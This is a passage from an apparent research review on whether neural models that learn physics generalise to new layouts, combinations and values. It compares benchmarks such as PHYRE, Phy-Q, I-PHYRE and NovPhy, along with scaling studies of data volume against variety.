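The single network is almost as good as the one that draws each sprite separately when tested on familiar combinations, but it is worse than guessing the average when tested on all combinations. A test on only familiar combinations would have shown almost none of the difference between the two networks.

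The last row shows that the right architecture is not enough. When some positions of a sprite never appeared in training, the compositional network failed at exactly those positions. In another experiment, the two sprites were always close enough that one partly hid the other, and the score on all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a variant with transparent sprites violated the sufficient-support condition and still scored 0.979.

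The theorem applies to PHYRE only loosely. One sprite can hide another but can't push it, and pushing is what a model has to learn in PHYRE. The theorem also assumes that the model already has the correct C, which in physics would include the rule for collisions. One could instead treat each touching pair of objects as a component and add up the pairs' effects. The support condition would then require training to include every kind of contact that occurs in the test, but not every layout.

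Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask what a model can learn when it isn't given a task's structure. Their tasks use short sequences of symbols. In the basic one, the answer to an input (x_1, x_2, x_3) is f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3), where f_1 and f_2 are random lookup tables. The model is trained only on inputs and answers, but it can still learn that two pairs (x_1, x_2) are interchangeable if they give the same answer whenever they are followed by the same x_3.

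Chang and colleagues define this precisely. Two fragments a and a′ in the same positions are functionally k-equivalent in the training set D if

1. D contains at least k pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has a where the other has a′, and
2. the answers agree in every such pair.

The k-coverage of a training set D, written Cover_k(D), is the set of all inputs reachable from a training input by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. This sense of coverage is narrower than the share of situations in a claim, because it depends on which comparisons the data allow. A learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for answering on inputs outside the set.

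In the experiments, small language models trained from scratch stayed at chance level, about 1 in 50, on inputs outside the coverage, however long they trained. They learned inputs inside the coverage faster when there were more supporting pairs. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples put every test input made of familiar elements within 1-coverage, but the models needed about 20,000 to solve them all.

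Chang and colleagues also prove that the number of examples such a learner needs grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same when they made the model 20 times larger, so a bigger model did not make up for missing comparisons.

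In PHYRE, the corresponding comparison would be between two scenes that differ only in a distant bar and have the same outcome, which would be evidence that the bar is irrelevant. Such pairs are rare because the bar moves only a little within a template, and many things change at once between templates. A model that learns only by swapping would therefore have little evidence that it can ignore the rest of the layout.

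Real physics is more regular than a random lookup table, and a model can exploit this. Chang and colleagues name two ways of generalising beyond coverage as they define it. A model can use a general property of a function, such as that some input never affects the answer, or it can reuse one operation in several places. Both are relevant to collisions, since distant objects don't affect a collision and the same law applies everywhere.

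In these theorems, a training set either meets the support conditions or doesn't, but real training sets fall short of them to different degrees. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) therefore introduces a continuous measure, module coverage, that ranges from uniform sampling to cases where some elements never appear in certain positions.

### Would a better architecture solve the problem?

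Designers can build both regularities into a network. One could therefore object that a model limited to local information cannot learn a layout rule, however few layouts it sees. The fault would then lie with the models rather than with PHYRE's coverage.

There is good evidence that a network's structure can rule out some shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same operation all over an image, could not have used the location shortcut in the star and moon task. *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (Chang, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Neural Physics Engine, a network that considers one object at a time. It ignores everything beyond a set distance, computes the effect of each remaining neighbour separately and adds up the effects. After training on balls bouncing inside rectangular and L-shaped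 walls, it still handled collisions well in layouts with protruding walls and free-standing obstacles. Two networks without the pairwise structure did not, and the researchers concluded that these had only memorised the geometry of the rectangular world. Removing the distance limit made the Neural Physics Engine's prediction error about ten times as large.

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, extended the approach to water, sand and other materials represented as thousands of particles. Each particle exchanges information only with those within a fixed radius. One version of the network receives relative positions but not absolute ones, so it doesn't have to learn from shifted training scenes that location is irrelevant. Their simulator worked with at least ten times as many particles as in training.

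But these designs reduce the coverage a model needs without eliminating it. Chang, Ullman and colleagues attribute their success to a design that makes the test data resemble the training data. Their network processes only the small area around each ball, so it can handle a new arrangement of walls if training included similar small areas. The balls moved freely in 50,000 simulated runs per world, without gravity, friction or rotation, so the data included many varied contacts.

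Building in locality is also harder for some shapes than for others. Two balls touch when their centres are close enough, but a ball can touch the end of a long bar while far from the bar's centre. Allen, Rubanova and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* that earlier graph networks had trouble with rigid bodies unless the shapes were very simple. Many of these networks represented an object by points on its surface and missed contacts far from any point. Computing interactions between whole faces made predictions about four times as accurate. The network in *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) instead receives the closest point on the other object, which is enough to resolve collisions even in very large scenes. PHYRE has bars and jars as well as balls, so a distance limit between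 centres would not be enough there.

The closest thing to a test of the objection on PHYRE is Li and colleagues' force-based model, which computes the separate influences on each object. It beat RPIN on the same new templates but still scored far lower than the best models do on familiar ones. Architecture clearly matters, but that result doesn't show whether the rest of the gap comes from coverage, small errors that add up, or the difficulty of aiming.

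Bakhtin and colleagues discourage solutions with extensive hand-coded assumptions specific to PHYRE. Locality is hardly specific to PHYRE, since it holds for collisions in general. But assuming locality doesn't make up for ball sizes missing from the training data. Size affects a collision, so even a local rule needs it as an input. If training includes only small balls, many local rules will fit the data but predict different outcomes for large ones. This is the same problem as with layouts, on a smaller scale, and it may be why Lange and colleagues' model failed when the size of the red ball changed. A designer could add further physics, such as how mass depends on size, so that the model has less to learn from the data. Otherwise the training data must include the missing sizes.

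Robotics has a similar difficulty with layouts. *Phoenix* (2026) presents a robot-control model that explicitly learns the structure of a scene. On LIBERO-Pro, which alters familiar manipulation tasks, the model succeeded 91.3% of the time when objects looked different and 98.5% when instructions were reworded. Its success rate was 42.6% when objects were in new positions, the highest of any model in the comparison. The robot also has to reach for an object in its new place, so these failures don't necessarily reflect a poor understanding of physics. They do show that a model designed around scene structure can still depend heavily on where objects were during training.

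## Does more varied training data lead to wider generalisation?

The obvious remedy for thin coverage is more training data, which can mean more volume (the number of training examples) or more variety (the range of situations they come from). More tasks from the same PHYRE templates would add volume but very little variety. Adding templates increases variety but usually volume too, so if a model then improves, it is hard to know which helped.

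### More videos of the same kinds of motion

Kang and colleagues ran one experiment that increased only the amount of training data. They trained video-generation models from scratch on simulated clips of a ball moving at constant speed, a ball falling along a curve, or two balls colliding. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the correct ones.

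In training, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4, in a world 10 units wide. The three training sets, of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, all came from these ranges, so the larger sets only filled them more densely.

Within the training ranges, the models were almost perfect. For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that the measuring method gives on correct videos. When the radius, the speed or both were outside the training ranges, with speeds as low as 0 or as high as 6, the same model's error rose to 0.427, about 35 times as large.

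Neither more data nor larger models closed this gap. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, a model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 outside the ranges. On the largest training set, a model with 310 million parameters did worse than this one, and an even larger model brought no improvement. In the collision task, the researchers also supplied the starting state as numbers, which slightly increased the errors outside the ranges, or as text, which increased them much more.

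Pre-training on internet video, which is far more varied, did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available video model, on the constant-speed task. Its error was 0.051 within the training ranges and 0.908 outside them. They attributed this to the difference between internet videos and the task's bare scenes. They tested only one model on one task, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained video models in general.

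A separate experiment kept the number of training videos at 200,000 and changed which speeds they included. When the training speeds were only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the models tended to turn balls of medium speed into slow or fast ones. With a narrower gap, the models got most of the missing speeds right. Putting some of the missing speeds back, without adding videos, also helped. In the collision task, the researchers left out square regions from the range of possible speed combinations for the two balls. Errors were small when training data surrounded the missing square but large when the square lay at the edge of the range.

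These experiments separate the effects of data volume and variety fairly well, at least for very simple motion. Training on a hundred times more videos from the same ranges did not improve predictions at unfamiliar speeds, but training on the same number of videos with a better spread did. The better spread only helped models handle cases between familiar ones, though. They still did not learn that a ball left alone keeps its velocity, which would have been enough to get every speed right.

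### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar cases the models imitate the most similar training videos instead of applying a physical law. To test this, they trained a model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then tested it on slower ones. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the researchers also trained on mirrored videos, in which balls moved left, slow balls moving right occasionally reversed direction after the third frame. Mirroring is a common way to add variety to training data, but here it gave the model leftward examples that it sometimes copied in the wrong cases.

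If the model is matching cases, it is probably matching images, and a slow ball hardly moves in three frames. It can't simply be choosing the video with the closest velocity, because a ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one.

The researchers then made pairs of features conflict to find out which matter most when the model matches a new case to its training videos. In one test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, and the model then received the opening frames of a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue ball turned into a blue square and the red square into a red ball, so colour took priority over shape. Tests of all six pairings of colour, size, velocity and shape gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, with each feature taking priority over those after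 it.

Control experiments support the idea that these changes came from the conflict. When all the balls were red, the model kept their sizes and speeds accurately. Replacing the network that compresses the videos also left the order unchanged in the comparisons the researchers repeated.

However, the order isn't fixed. The clearest results came from extreme values, such as speeds of 1 and 4. Over a continuous range of sizes and speeds, the model mostly preserved both, with only a slight preference for size. When the two shapes were a ball and a ring, a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model preserves whatever would take the most pixels to change. Recolouring an object changes nearly all its pixels, while turning a ball into a square changes only the corners. Turning a ring into a ball changes more, because the middle has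 to be filled in. If they are right, the priorities come from how the images look and have little to do with physics.

The models could still recombine parts of their training videos. In one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, or the ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The model trained on these videos correctly generated both moving at once. But when the red ball never appeared in another training set's bouncing videos, the model sometimes generated videos in which the ball vanished after a collision.

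### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues ran their largest experiment in PHYRE's simulator, with four of eight types of object in each scene. They call each of the 70 combinations a template, though these are looser than PHYRE's own templates because object sizes and positions varied randomly. They generated 100,000 videos per template, trained models on 6, 30 or 60 templates, and tested them on ten others. Ten people judged from their first impression whether each video the models generated obeyed the laws of physics.

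The table gives the results for the largest model. The last two columns show how closely the generated frames matched the correct ones, measured in decibels, where higher is better.

| Training templates | Training videos | Implausible, familiar templates | Implausible, unseen templates | Match, familiar templates | Match, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% | 32.8 | 25.5 |
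| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% | 32.4 | 27.3 |

Most of the drop from 67% to 10% came with the first 30 templates. The later drop from 18% to 10% is less certain, because the raters saw only 100 videos from unseen templates for each model. Model size also mattered, as a smaller model trained on all 60 templates produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

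Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the diversity of combinations and not merely the volume of data. But their experiment doesn't separate the two, because the number of videos grew with the number of templates. Although all the models had the same number of training steps, the 60-template model was trained on ten times as many different videos as the model with the smallest set. A useful control would be to train on 60 templates with only 10,000 videos each, which would match the total in the smallest set.

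Variety is still the more likely cause. The 6-template model made implausible videos only 3% of the time on familiar templates, so it had enough training videos to learn those. The one-ball experiments also showed no benefit from volume alone.

The 67% is informative because the six templates were chosen so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once. A model that had learned how each pair interacts should have handled new groups of four, but these models evidently needed to see many of the larger groups too. This fits Lange and colleagues' suspicion that their own PHYRE model tied each collision to the rest of the scene.

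The plausibility ratings make the improvement look larger than it was, because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome. Measured against the correct videos, moving from 6 to 60 templates cut squared error on unseen templates by roughly a third (a gain of 1.8 decibels). The 60-template model's error on unseen templates was still about three times its error on familiar ones. In most of the implausible videos that Kang and colleagues examined, objects vanished or changed shape, so variety helped partly by teaching the model to keep objects intact. Solving a PHYRE puzzle also requires predicting the objects' paths accurately.

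### Games with generated levels

Researchers who train game-playing agents had studied variety earlier, using programs that generate new levels automatically. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained every agent for the same 256 million time steps and varied only the number of different levels it played.

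After training on 100 levels, an agent solved 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the figures were 97.7% and 95.9%, and with 16,000 they were nearly equal, at 98.0% and 97.8%. An agent with a simpler network solved only 78.4% of new levels after training on 4,000. In a maze game, it took about 64,000 training mazes to bring the gap below one percentage point.

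Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

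These numbers make PHYRE's 25 templates per tier look very few. A CoinRun level is arguably closer to a PHYRE template than to a single PHYRE task, because each level has its own layout. The comparison is rough because every CoinRun level has the same goal, while a new PHYRE template may require a new method.

The new levels in CoinRun and Procgen also came from the same generator as the training levels, so these were in-distribution tests, and success on them shows that an agent has learned what the generator produces. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, also tested agents on levels designed by people and found that success there depended heavily on the generator's design. A generator can produce any number of levels and still leave out the kinds that people would make.

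*Kinetix* (2024) applies the same approach to physics by training agents on a very large number of generated two-dimensional physics tasks. This removes PHYRE's dependence on a few hand-made layouts, but what the agents can learn still depends on what the generator produces. Tasks designed independently of the generator therefore test physical reasoning better than more generated tasks do.

### Varying the data while keeping its amount fixed

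Robotics has produced more direct comparisons of variety and volume. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding. It describes a study of robot grippers in which success in new places kept improving as training included more environments and objects, but further demonstrations in the same environments eventually stopped helping. The survey still calls for experiments that vary quantity and diversity independently and keep the training method fixed.

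Some recent studies come close to answering this question. *EgoVerse* (2026) trained robot models on recordings of people doing everyday tasks, such as folding clothes. With the hours of recording fixed, adding scenes steadily reduced the models' prediction error in unseen scenes, although prediction error is not the same as success at the task. Outside physics, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 20,000 programming problems split across four kinds of exercise led to better results on outside benchmarks than training on 20,000 of one kind.

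*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) suggests that variety helps when the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. If a robot always sees an instruction with the same layout, it can learn to repeat one movement and ignore the scene. Quadrupling the number of original demonstrations, with the number of training steps fixed, still left success on altered tasks at least 34 points below success on familiar ones. Varying the scenes helped even though the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, since the robot now had to use what it saw.

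More variety does not always help, and adding environments indiscriminately can evidently make training worse even for the situations it covers. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with both images and text, again outside physics. With 256 training samples per environment, success on in-distribution tests peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. The agents with 160 environments had four times as much data, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop. Training on a chosen subset of the environments gave better results on every test than training on all of them.

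### Transfer to other benchmarks

A wider test of generalisation is to train a model on one collection of physics problems and test it on another made by different people. Two studies from 2026 did this with vision-language models.

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalPhys, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions on images and videos. Experts drew a causal graph for each question, showing which objects, properties and events affect which others. The researchers used a larger language model to turn these graphs into written explanations, then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, on the explanations and answers for 90% of the questions.

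On the remaining questions, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.7%. On PhysBench, a separate benchmark of about 10,000 questions, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.3% without further training. It rose by 8.1 points on questions about relationships between objects and by 3.8 points on dynamics, but did not change on questions about object properties.

A four-point gain over so many questions is unlikely to be luck in the choice of questions, so something transferred, though it is less clear what. Fine-tuning on the answers alone had already raised accuracy on CausalPhys to 67.6%, although the model's explanations then included fewer than half as many of the correct causal relations as before. Tang and colleagues did not report how this answer-only model did on PhysBench, so the gain there could come from learning about causes or from practice with questions of this kind.

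*PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on physics problems that the model helped to create. The model writes short programs that set up scenes in which rigid objects are thrown, collide or move along surfaces. A simulator runs each scene and, for some questions, runs it again with certain objects removed. It then produces a multiple-choice question with a known answer. The model answers the question from a video of the original run and receives a reward if it is correct.

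The overall gains were small. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 53.5% on PhysBench, from 53.9% to 54.5% on CausalPhys, which includes real-world videos, and from 37.1% to 39.5% on ContPhy, whose scenes involve fluids, cloth, ropes and soft bodies. (PhysBench scores from the two studies are not comparable. Hu and colleagues report only 49.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is newer than the model that scored 58.3% before fine-tuning in the other study.)

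Hu and colleagues emphasise the larger gains on particular kinds of question. On ContPhy's "Goal-Pit" questions, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. They take the ContPhy results as evidence that the model has learned an abstract ability to work out what happens when something is removed. But there are only 90 Goal-Pit questions, so the gain is 22 more correct answers. These questions also closely resemble the training questions. Both ask, in nearly the same words, how to make a certain ball drop into a certain pit, and both offer removing walls and other balls as answers. The questions about removing objects also closely resemble the training questions, and accuracy on them rose by 7.4 points, or nine answers.

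These two question types account for 31 of the 48 additional correct answers on ContPhy. On the other 1,738 questions, the gain was about one point. By material, accuracy rose by 6.2 points for soft bodies, 3.6 for fluids and 1.3 for ropes, and fell by 0.9 for cloth. Hu and colleagues show two example questions, both from soft-body scenes, so familiar wording may also explain much of the soft-body gain.

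The researchers also trained a version without the simulated removals or the training questions based on them, and it scored only 21.1% on Goal-Pit. This shows that the removals and questions together were responsible for the gain. Because the researchers dropped both at once, the result doesn't show whether the model learned to reason about removal or became better at this form of question. Answering a familiar form of question about an unfamiliar material is still generalisation, though of a narrow kind.

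There is little sign that PhysEvolve taught general physics that applies to real-world video. A simpler form of self-training, without simulated removals, scored 55.8% on CausalPhys, higher than PhysEvolve's 54.5%. PhysEvolve improved by 11 points on questions about flowing fluids, compared with 13 for the simpler method. Its accuracy fell by two points on predicting collisions, which it had been trained on in simulation. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

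### How large a gain would show a general skill?

A gain first has to be larger than chance would produce. After PhysEvolve's training, 754 of the model's PhysBench answers changed from wrong to right, and 700 changed from right to wrong. If training had only shuffled its answers, the two numbers would typically differ by about √1,454, or 38. The actual difference of 54 is not much larger. On questions about thrown objects, the model gained 69 and lost 33, and that difference of 36 is well beyond the 10 or so expected from shuffling. With about 1,450 changed answers, an overall gain on PhysBench would have to be at least 0.8 points to stand out clearly from chance, and more if results vary between training runs.

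No fixed number of points shows a general skill, but the gain on the original benchmark is a useful comparison. If a model has learned how objects interact, it should improve by a similar amount on other questions that need the same physics. Fine-tuning on CausalPhys added 17.2 points on its own held-out questions and 3.8 points on PhysBench's dynamics questions, less than a quarter as much. A gain of about ten points on those dynamics questions, spread across throwing, collisions and other motion, would be much stronger evidence, unless a model fine-tuned on answers alone showed the same gain. PhysEvolve gained 8.8 points on throwing, but only 2.2 on collisions and 1.7 on other motion.

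## Which ways of splitting training and test tasks show that a rule was learned?

Transfer to another benchmark is hard to interpret because nobody controls how its questions relate to the training questions. Within a single benchmark, the designers can control this by choosing which tasks to hold out. PHYRE holds out templates at random, so its cross-template test may require a rule that training never covered. For example, if only one template requires tipping over a jar and that template is in the test set, an agent can fail it even after learning every rule the training tasks cover.

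### New layouts with a familiar rule

Xue and colleagues designed Phy-Q, a set of Angry Birds puzzles, to remove this ambiguity. The player must destroy every pig by shooting birds from a slingshot. Each of the 15 scenarios has between two and eight templates that share one general rule. Some scenarios involve basic motion such as rolling, falling, sliding or bouncing. Others require the player to compare weights or heights, find the weak point of a structure, or shoot at the right moment. An agent trains on some of a scenario's templates, usually three, and is tested on the rest. In the rolling scenario, for example, one training template requires rolling a ball down a ramp into a pig behind an obstacle, and one test template requires rolling a ball into a pig that no direct shot can reach.

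Xue and colleagues also tried to remove the need for precise aim. In PHYRE, even a player who knows what to do usually needs several attempts. In Phy-Q, a player only has to hit the right object, and the exact point matters little. Agents can use software that calculates how to hit a chosen target, and human players see the bird's path.

The researchers trained four neural networks, two on screenshots and two on symbolic descriptions of the objects. On new tasks from known templates, the symbolic networks passed about 33% and the screenshot networks about 24%. On new templates from the same scenarios, the symbolic networks passed 12% and 14%, and the screenshot networks 10% and 9%.

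Three hand-written agents, all former champions of an annual Angry Birds contest for computer programs, showed the opposite pattern. They passed only 14% to 15% of the tasks from known templates, but on new templates they passed almost twice as many tasks as the networks did. Their developers had never seen Phy-Q. One would expect this if the networks had learned layouts and the developers had written more general rules.

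However, much of the hand-written agents' lead comes from two scenarios that require only a direct shot at the pig. Without those, two of the champions, Eagle's Wing and Bambirds, passed 11.4% and 10.2% of the test tasks. Xue and colleagues leave both scenarios out of their overall measure, the Phy-Q score. For each of the other 13 scenarios, they take the agent's pass rate P_agent, subtract the human average P_human and divide by the standard deviation of the human pass rates. The average of these 13 values is Z, and

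Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 × Z / |Z_random|,

where Z_random is the value for an agent that shoots at random. Average human performance is therefore 100 and random shooting is 0. Bambirds scored 14, Eagle's Wing 12 and the third champion, Datalab, only 7, which is less than two of the networks. On the scenarios that need some physical reasoning, then, the hand-written rules had a much smaller advantage.

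Twenty volunteers, none of them experienced players, did far better, solving nearly all their tasks within the five attempts allowed. They needed 1.86 attempts on average and thought for about 24 seconds per task. This is good evidence that the tasks are reasonable and don't demand great accuracy, but it isn't a human result on the same split, because the volunteers had no training templates and the networks had only one attempt at each test task.

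The networks may also have had more trouble with aim than the design suggests. They had to choose one of 180 release angles, with the slingshot always fully stretched, rather than pick an object and let the software aim. A network could therefore have learned the right strategy and still missed. The networks also failed at least two thirds of the tasks on familiar templates, so some of their failures on new templates must reflect this general weakness. It can't explain, however, why the symbolic networks' pass rate fell by more than half.

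### Distractors, combinations and extra balls

Another approach alters familiar puzzles in one particular way. In *I-PHYRE*, agents train on ten basic games, each built around one idea such as a seesaw, a spring or a pendulum. They then play three sets of ten new games. The noisy games are the basic games with extra removable blocks that the player can ignore. The compositional games chain two basic games together or merge two of their ideas. The multi-ball games have at least two balls, which must all drop into the hole.

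The table compares random play, the agent that solved the most games overall, and 46 people, who had up to five attempts per game.

| Player | Basic | Noisy | Compositional | Multi-ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average success rate) | 92% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Best trained agent (games solved) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Random play (games solved) | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

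The noisy games add distracting blocks to the basic versions, to test only whether an agent depends on seeing exactly the blocks it saw in training. This agent solved eight of the ten, which suggests that it did not. That doesn't show that it recognised the extra blocks as irrelevant. The game deducts ten points for every block removed and one for every second. On the eight noisy games it solved, the agent earned between 7 and 24 points less than on the basic versions, so it probably removed some of the distracting blocks too.

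Other models did much worse with the same change. The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether a given sequence of removals would solve a game. The most accurate one was right 87.5% of the time on basic games but only 59.8% on noisy ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Low scores on the compositional games are harder to interpret because these games are also more difficult. Random search takes longer to solve them, and people did somewhat worse on them. *I-PHYRE* examines the failures by checking whether the agents removed the blocks in the best order. For three families of agents, between 48% and 68% of failures had the right order but the wrong timing. Order was the main problem in the compositional games, which supports the view that the agents could not combine what they had learned. In the noisy games, the agents failed mainly on timing, which is closer to a problem of aim.

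The multi-ball result shows why a split needs a chance baseline. Random play also solved three out of ten, so that score is not evidence of generalisation.

Xu and colleagues adapted I-PHYRE for vision-language models by numbering the blocks in the pictures. Besides the basic games, I-PHYRE has three other sets, which test transfer only for a model that trained on the basic games. For any other model, they are simply different puzzles, some of them harder.

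### Changing the physics

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) keeps five of Phy-Q's scenarios but changes the world in which they take place. It applies eight novelties to each scenario, which gives 40 new templates, and pairs each with a matching normal template. An agent trains on the normal template, then is tested on up to 40 more normal tasks followed by 40 with the novelty. Every solution to the novel tasks involves the novelty.

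The table gives the share of changed tasks passed by a DQN that stopped learning after training, by a DQN with an added component for adapting to novelties, and by people. The figures cover the last 20 of 40 changed tasks for the networks and the last two of four for people.

| What changed | Fixed DQN | Adapting DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 65% | 79% | 95% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 6% | 73% | 85% |
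| An upward air current is stronger | 7% | 56% | 78% |
| Round wooden objects are magnetic | 10% | 75% | 69% |
| The slingshot is on the right | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Gravity is inverted | 0% | 1% | 92% |
| The air current pushes down | 7% | 45% | 78% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 27% | 21% | 76% |

The fixed DQN may have learned physics despite its results in the first column. A player who understood the normal game perfectly would also miss at first if an air current became stronger, because the current's strength isn't visible. The player would have to see a shot go wrong and correct for it, which the fixed DQN could not do. It did much better with the colour change, which hardly affects what the player has to do.

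The adapting DQN had a fairer chance, but by the last 20 tasks it had already played 20 from the same changed template, while people had played two. As with the PHYRE agent that learned during the test, success here shows that a network can learn a new situation quickly, not that it already had a rule that covered it. Gamage and colleagues note that the adapting networks still did worse than people after the same number of tasks.

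The adapting networks aimed with the supplied software, which calculates paths for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. Gamage and colleagues attribute the zero scores to this software. The networks had no way to aim, but a reader who saw only the scores might well conclude that they could not understand inverted gravity.

Gamage and colleagues designed each changed task to require a different solution from its normal counterpart, so that an agent could not pass by repeating what it did before. An agent may therefore fail because it can't find the new solution, even if it could have handled the new physics in an otherwise familiar task.

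### Values beyond the training range

The stronger air current also tests a physical value beyond the training range. Such tests can distinguish learning a law from interpolating between familiar cases, but only if the model can find out the new value. Kang and colleagues' video models could do this, because the opening frames showed the ball's speed. Their large errors at unfamiliar speeds are therefore stronger evidence of a missing rule than the fixed DQN's 7%.

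A model may also pass such a test without learning the law if its designers built it in, as Li and colleagues did with Newton's second law.

### Random practice levels and hand-made tests

In the Virtual Tools game, the player chooses one of three unfamiliar objects and places it in the scene once, to get a red object into a green area. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, trained a DQN on 4,500 randomly generated levels and tested it on 20 they designed by hand. The network could keep learning while it attempted each test level, but it solved them at a rate barely above chance. The 94 people who played solved 81% of the levels on average and needed about 4.5 attempts per level.

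If the network had done well, this split would have ruled out tricks that work only on the generator's levels, which a test on more generated levels cannot do. The objection to PHYRE's random split also applies to this failure. Randomly generated levels may seldom require a catapult or a bridge, in which case the network had little chance to learn about them. Allen and colleagues conclude that general policies are hard to learn from repeated play on similar levels, but that is a rather broad conclusion to draw from one type of network.

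The levels themselves are solvable. The researchers also wrote a program that tries placements in a built-in physics simulator with slightly random collisions, makes the most promising one, and learns from the result. It needed 4.24 attempts on average, about the same as people. On ten further levels, six of them of new types, the levels that were hard for people were mostly hard for the program too (the correlation was 0.95), without any adjustment. Because its physics was built in, the program is no evidence that a network can learn physics, but it shows that general physics and a sensible search are enough for levels it had not been tuned to.

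Twelve of the original levels form six pairs, and the levels in each pair differ slightly in their objects or goal. In every pair, people needed more attempts on one level than on the other, and in four pairs their first moves also differed. An agent that had only learned to choose actions by a level's general appearance would probably play both levels in a pair the same way.

*OGRE* (Allen, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a split by object, which tests whether an agent can reason about objects it never saw in training.

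### What each split can rule out

A high score on a well-made split is evidence against one explanation of success, provided the score is clearly above chance. A low score usually has several possible explanations, and the table lists the main ones.

| Split | Explanation of success it rules out | Explanation of failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, known templates | The agent memorised the training tasks | Poor aim, or too little training |
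| Random new templates (PHYRE) | The agent learned a separate recipe for each layout | Training never included the necessary rule |
| New templates, same scenario (Phy-Q) | The rule works only on the training layouts | The agent learned another rule that also fitted the training tasks |
| Added distractors (I-PHYRE) | The agent needs exactly the blocks it trained on | Extra blocks make correct timing harder |
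| New combinations (I-PHYRE) | The agent repeats one learned solution | The combined games are harder in themselves |
| More balls (I-PHYRE) | The solution works only for a single ball | Several balls require more exact timing |
| Changed physics (NovPhy) | The agent always responds to a layout in the same way | The agent can't see the change, or its aiming software can't handle it |
| Values beyond the training range | The agent interpolates between familiar values | The scene doesn't reveal the new value |
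| Random practice, hand-made test (Virtual Tools) | The agent exploits habits of the level generator | The generator seldom produces the necessary situations |

Only the Phy-Q split directly addresses the complaint that training may not have included the necessary rule, and it does so by relying on its designers to say what the rule is.

### Who decides what counts as the same rule?

Melnik and colleagues note that physical concepts are to some extent "a question of abstraction", and their survey lists only two, collision and falling, for both Phy-Q and PHYRE. At that level of abstraction, all 15 Phy-Q scenarios involve the same physics, and PHYRE's random split is as fair as Phy-Q's. If the concepts are defined in enough detail, every template has its own rule and no split is fair. Xue and colleagues chose a level in between, and another designer could reasonably have chosen a different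 one.

The choice of training and test tasks affects the results. In Phy-Q's "relative height" scenario, one training template requires the player to topple the block on the taller of two supports, and the other requires a shot at the tallest block to start a chain of falling blocks. One of the two test templates requires the player to topple the block on the shorter support, because the taller support can't fall through the gap. An agent that had learned to always choose the greater height would have a rule that fits all its training tasks, but it would fail this test template. The designers' rule is to move the object with the correct height, so the agent must work out which height is correct.

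The "adequate timing" scenario has only one training template, in which the player must wait until two balls have rolled down a ramp before shooting the second bird. In the test template, the player must shoot the second bird before a ball blocks the way. An agent could easily learn from the training template that waiting helps.

Other test templates nearly repeat training templates. In the bouncing scenario, one training template requires bouncing the bird upwards off a lower surface to reach a pig, and one test template requires the same with a big pig. An average over all scenarios therefore mixes small changes of layout with a near reversal of the training task.

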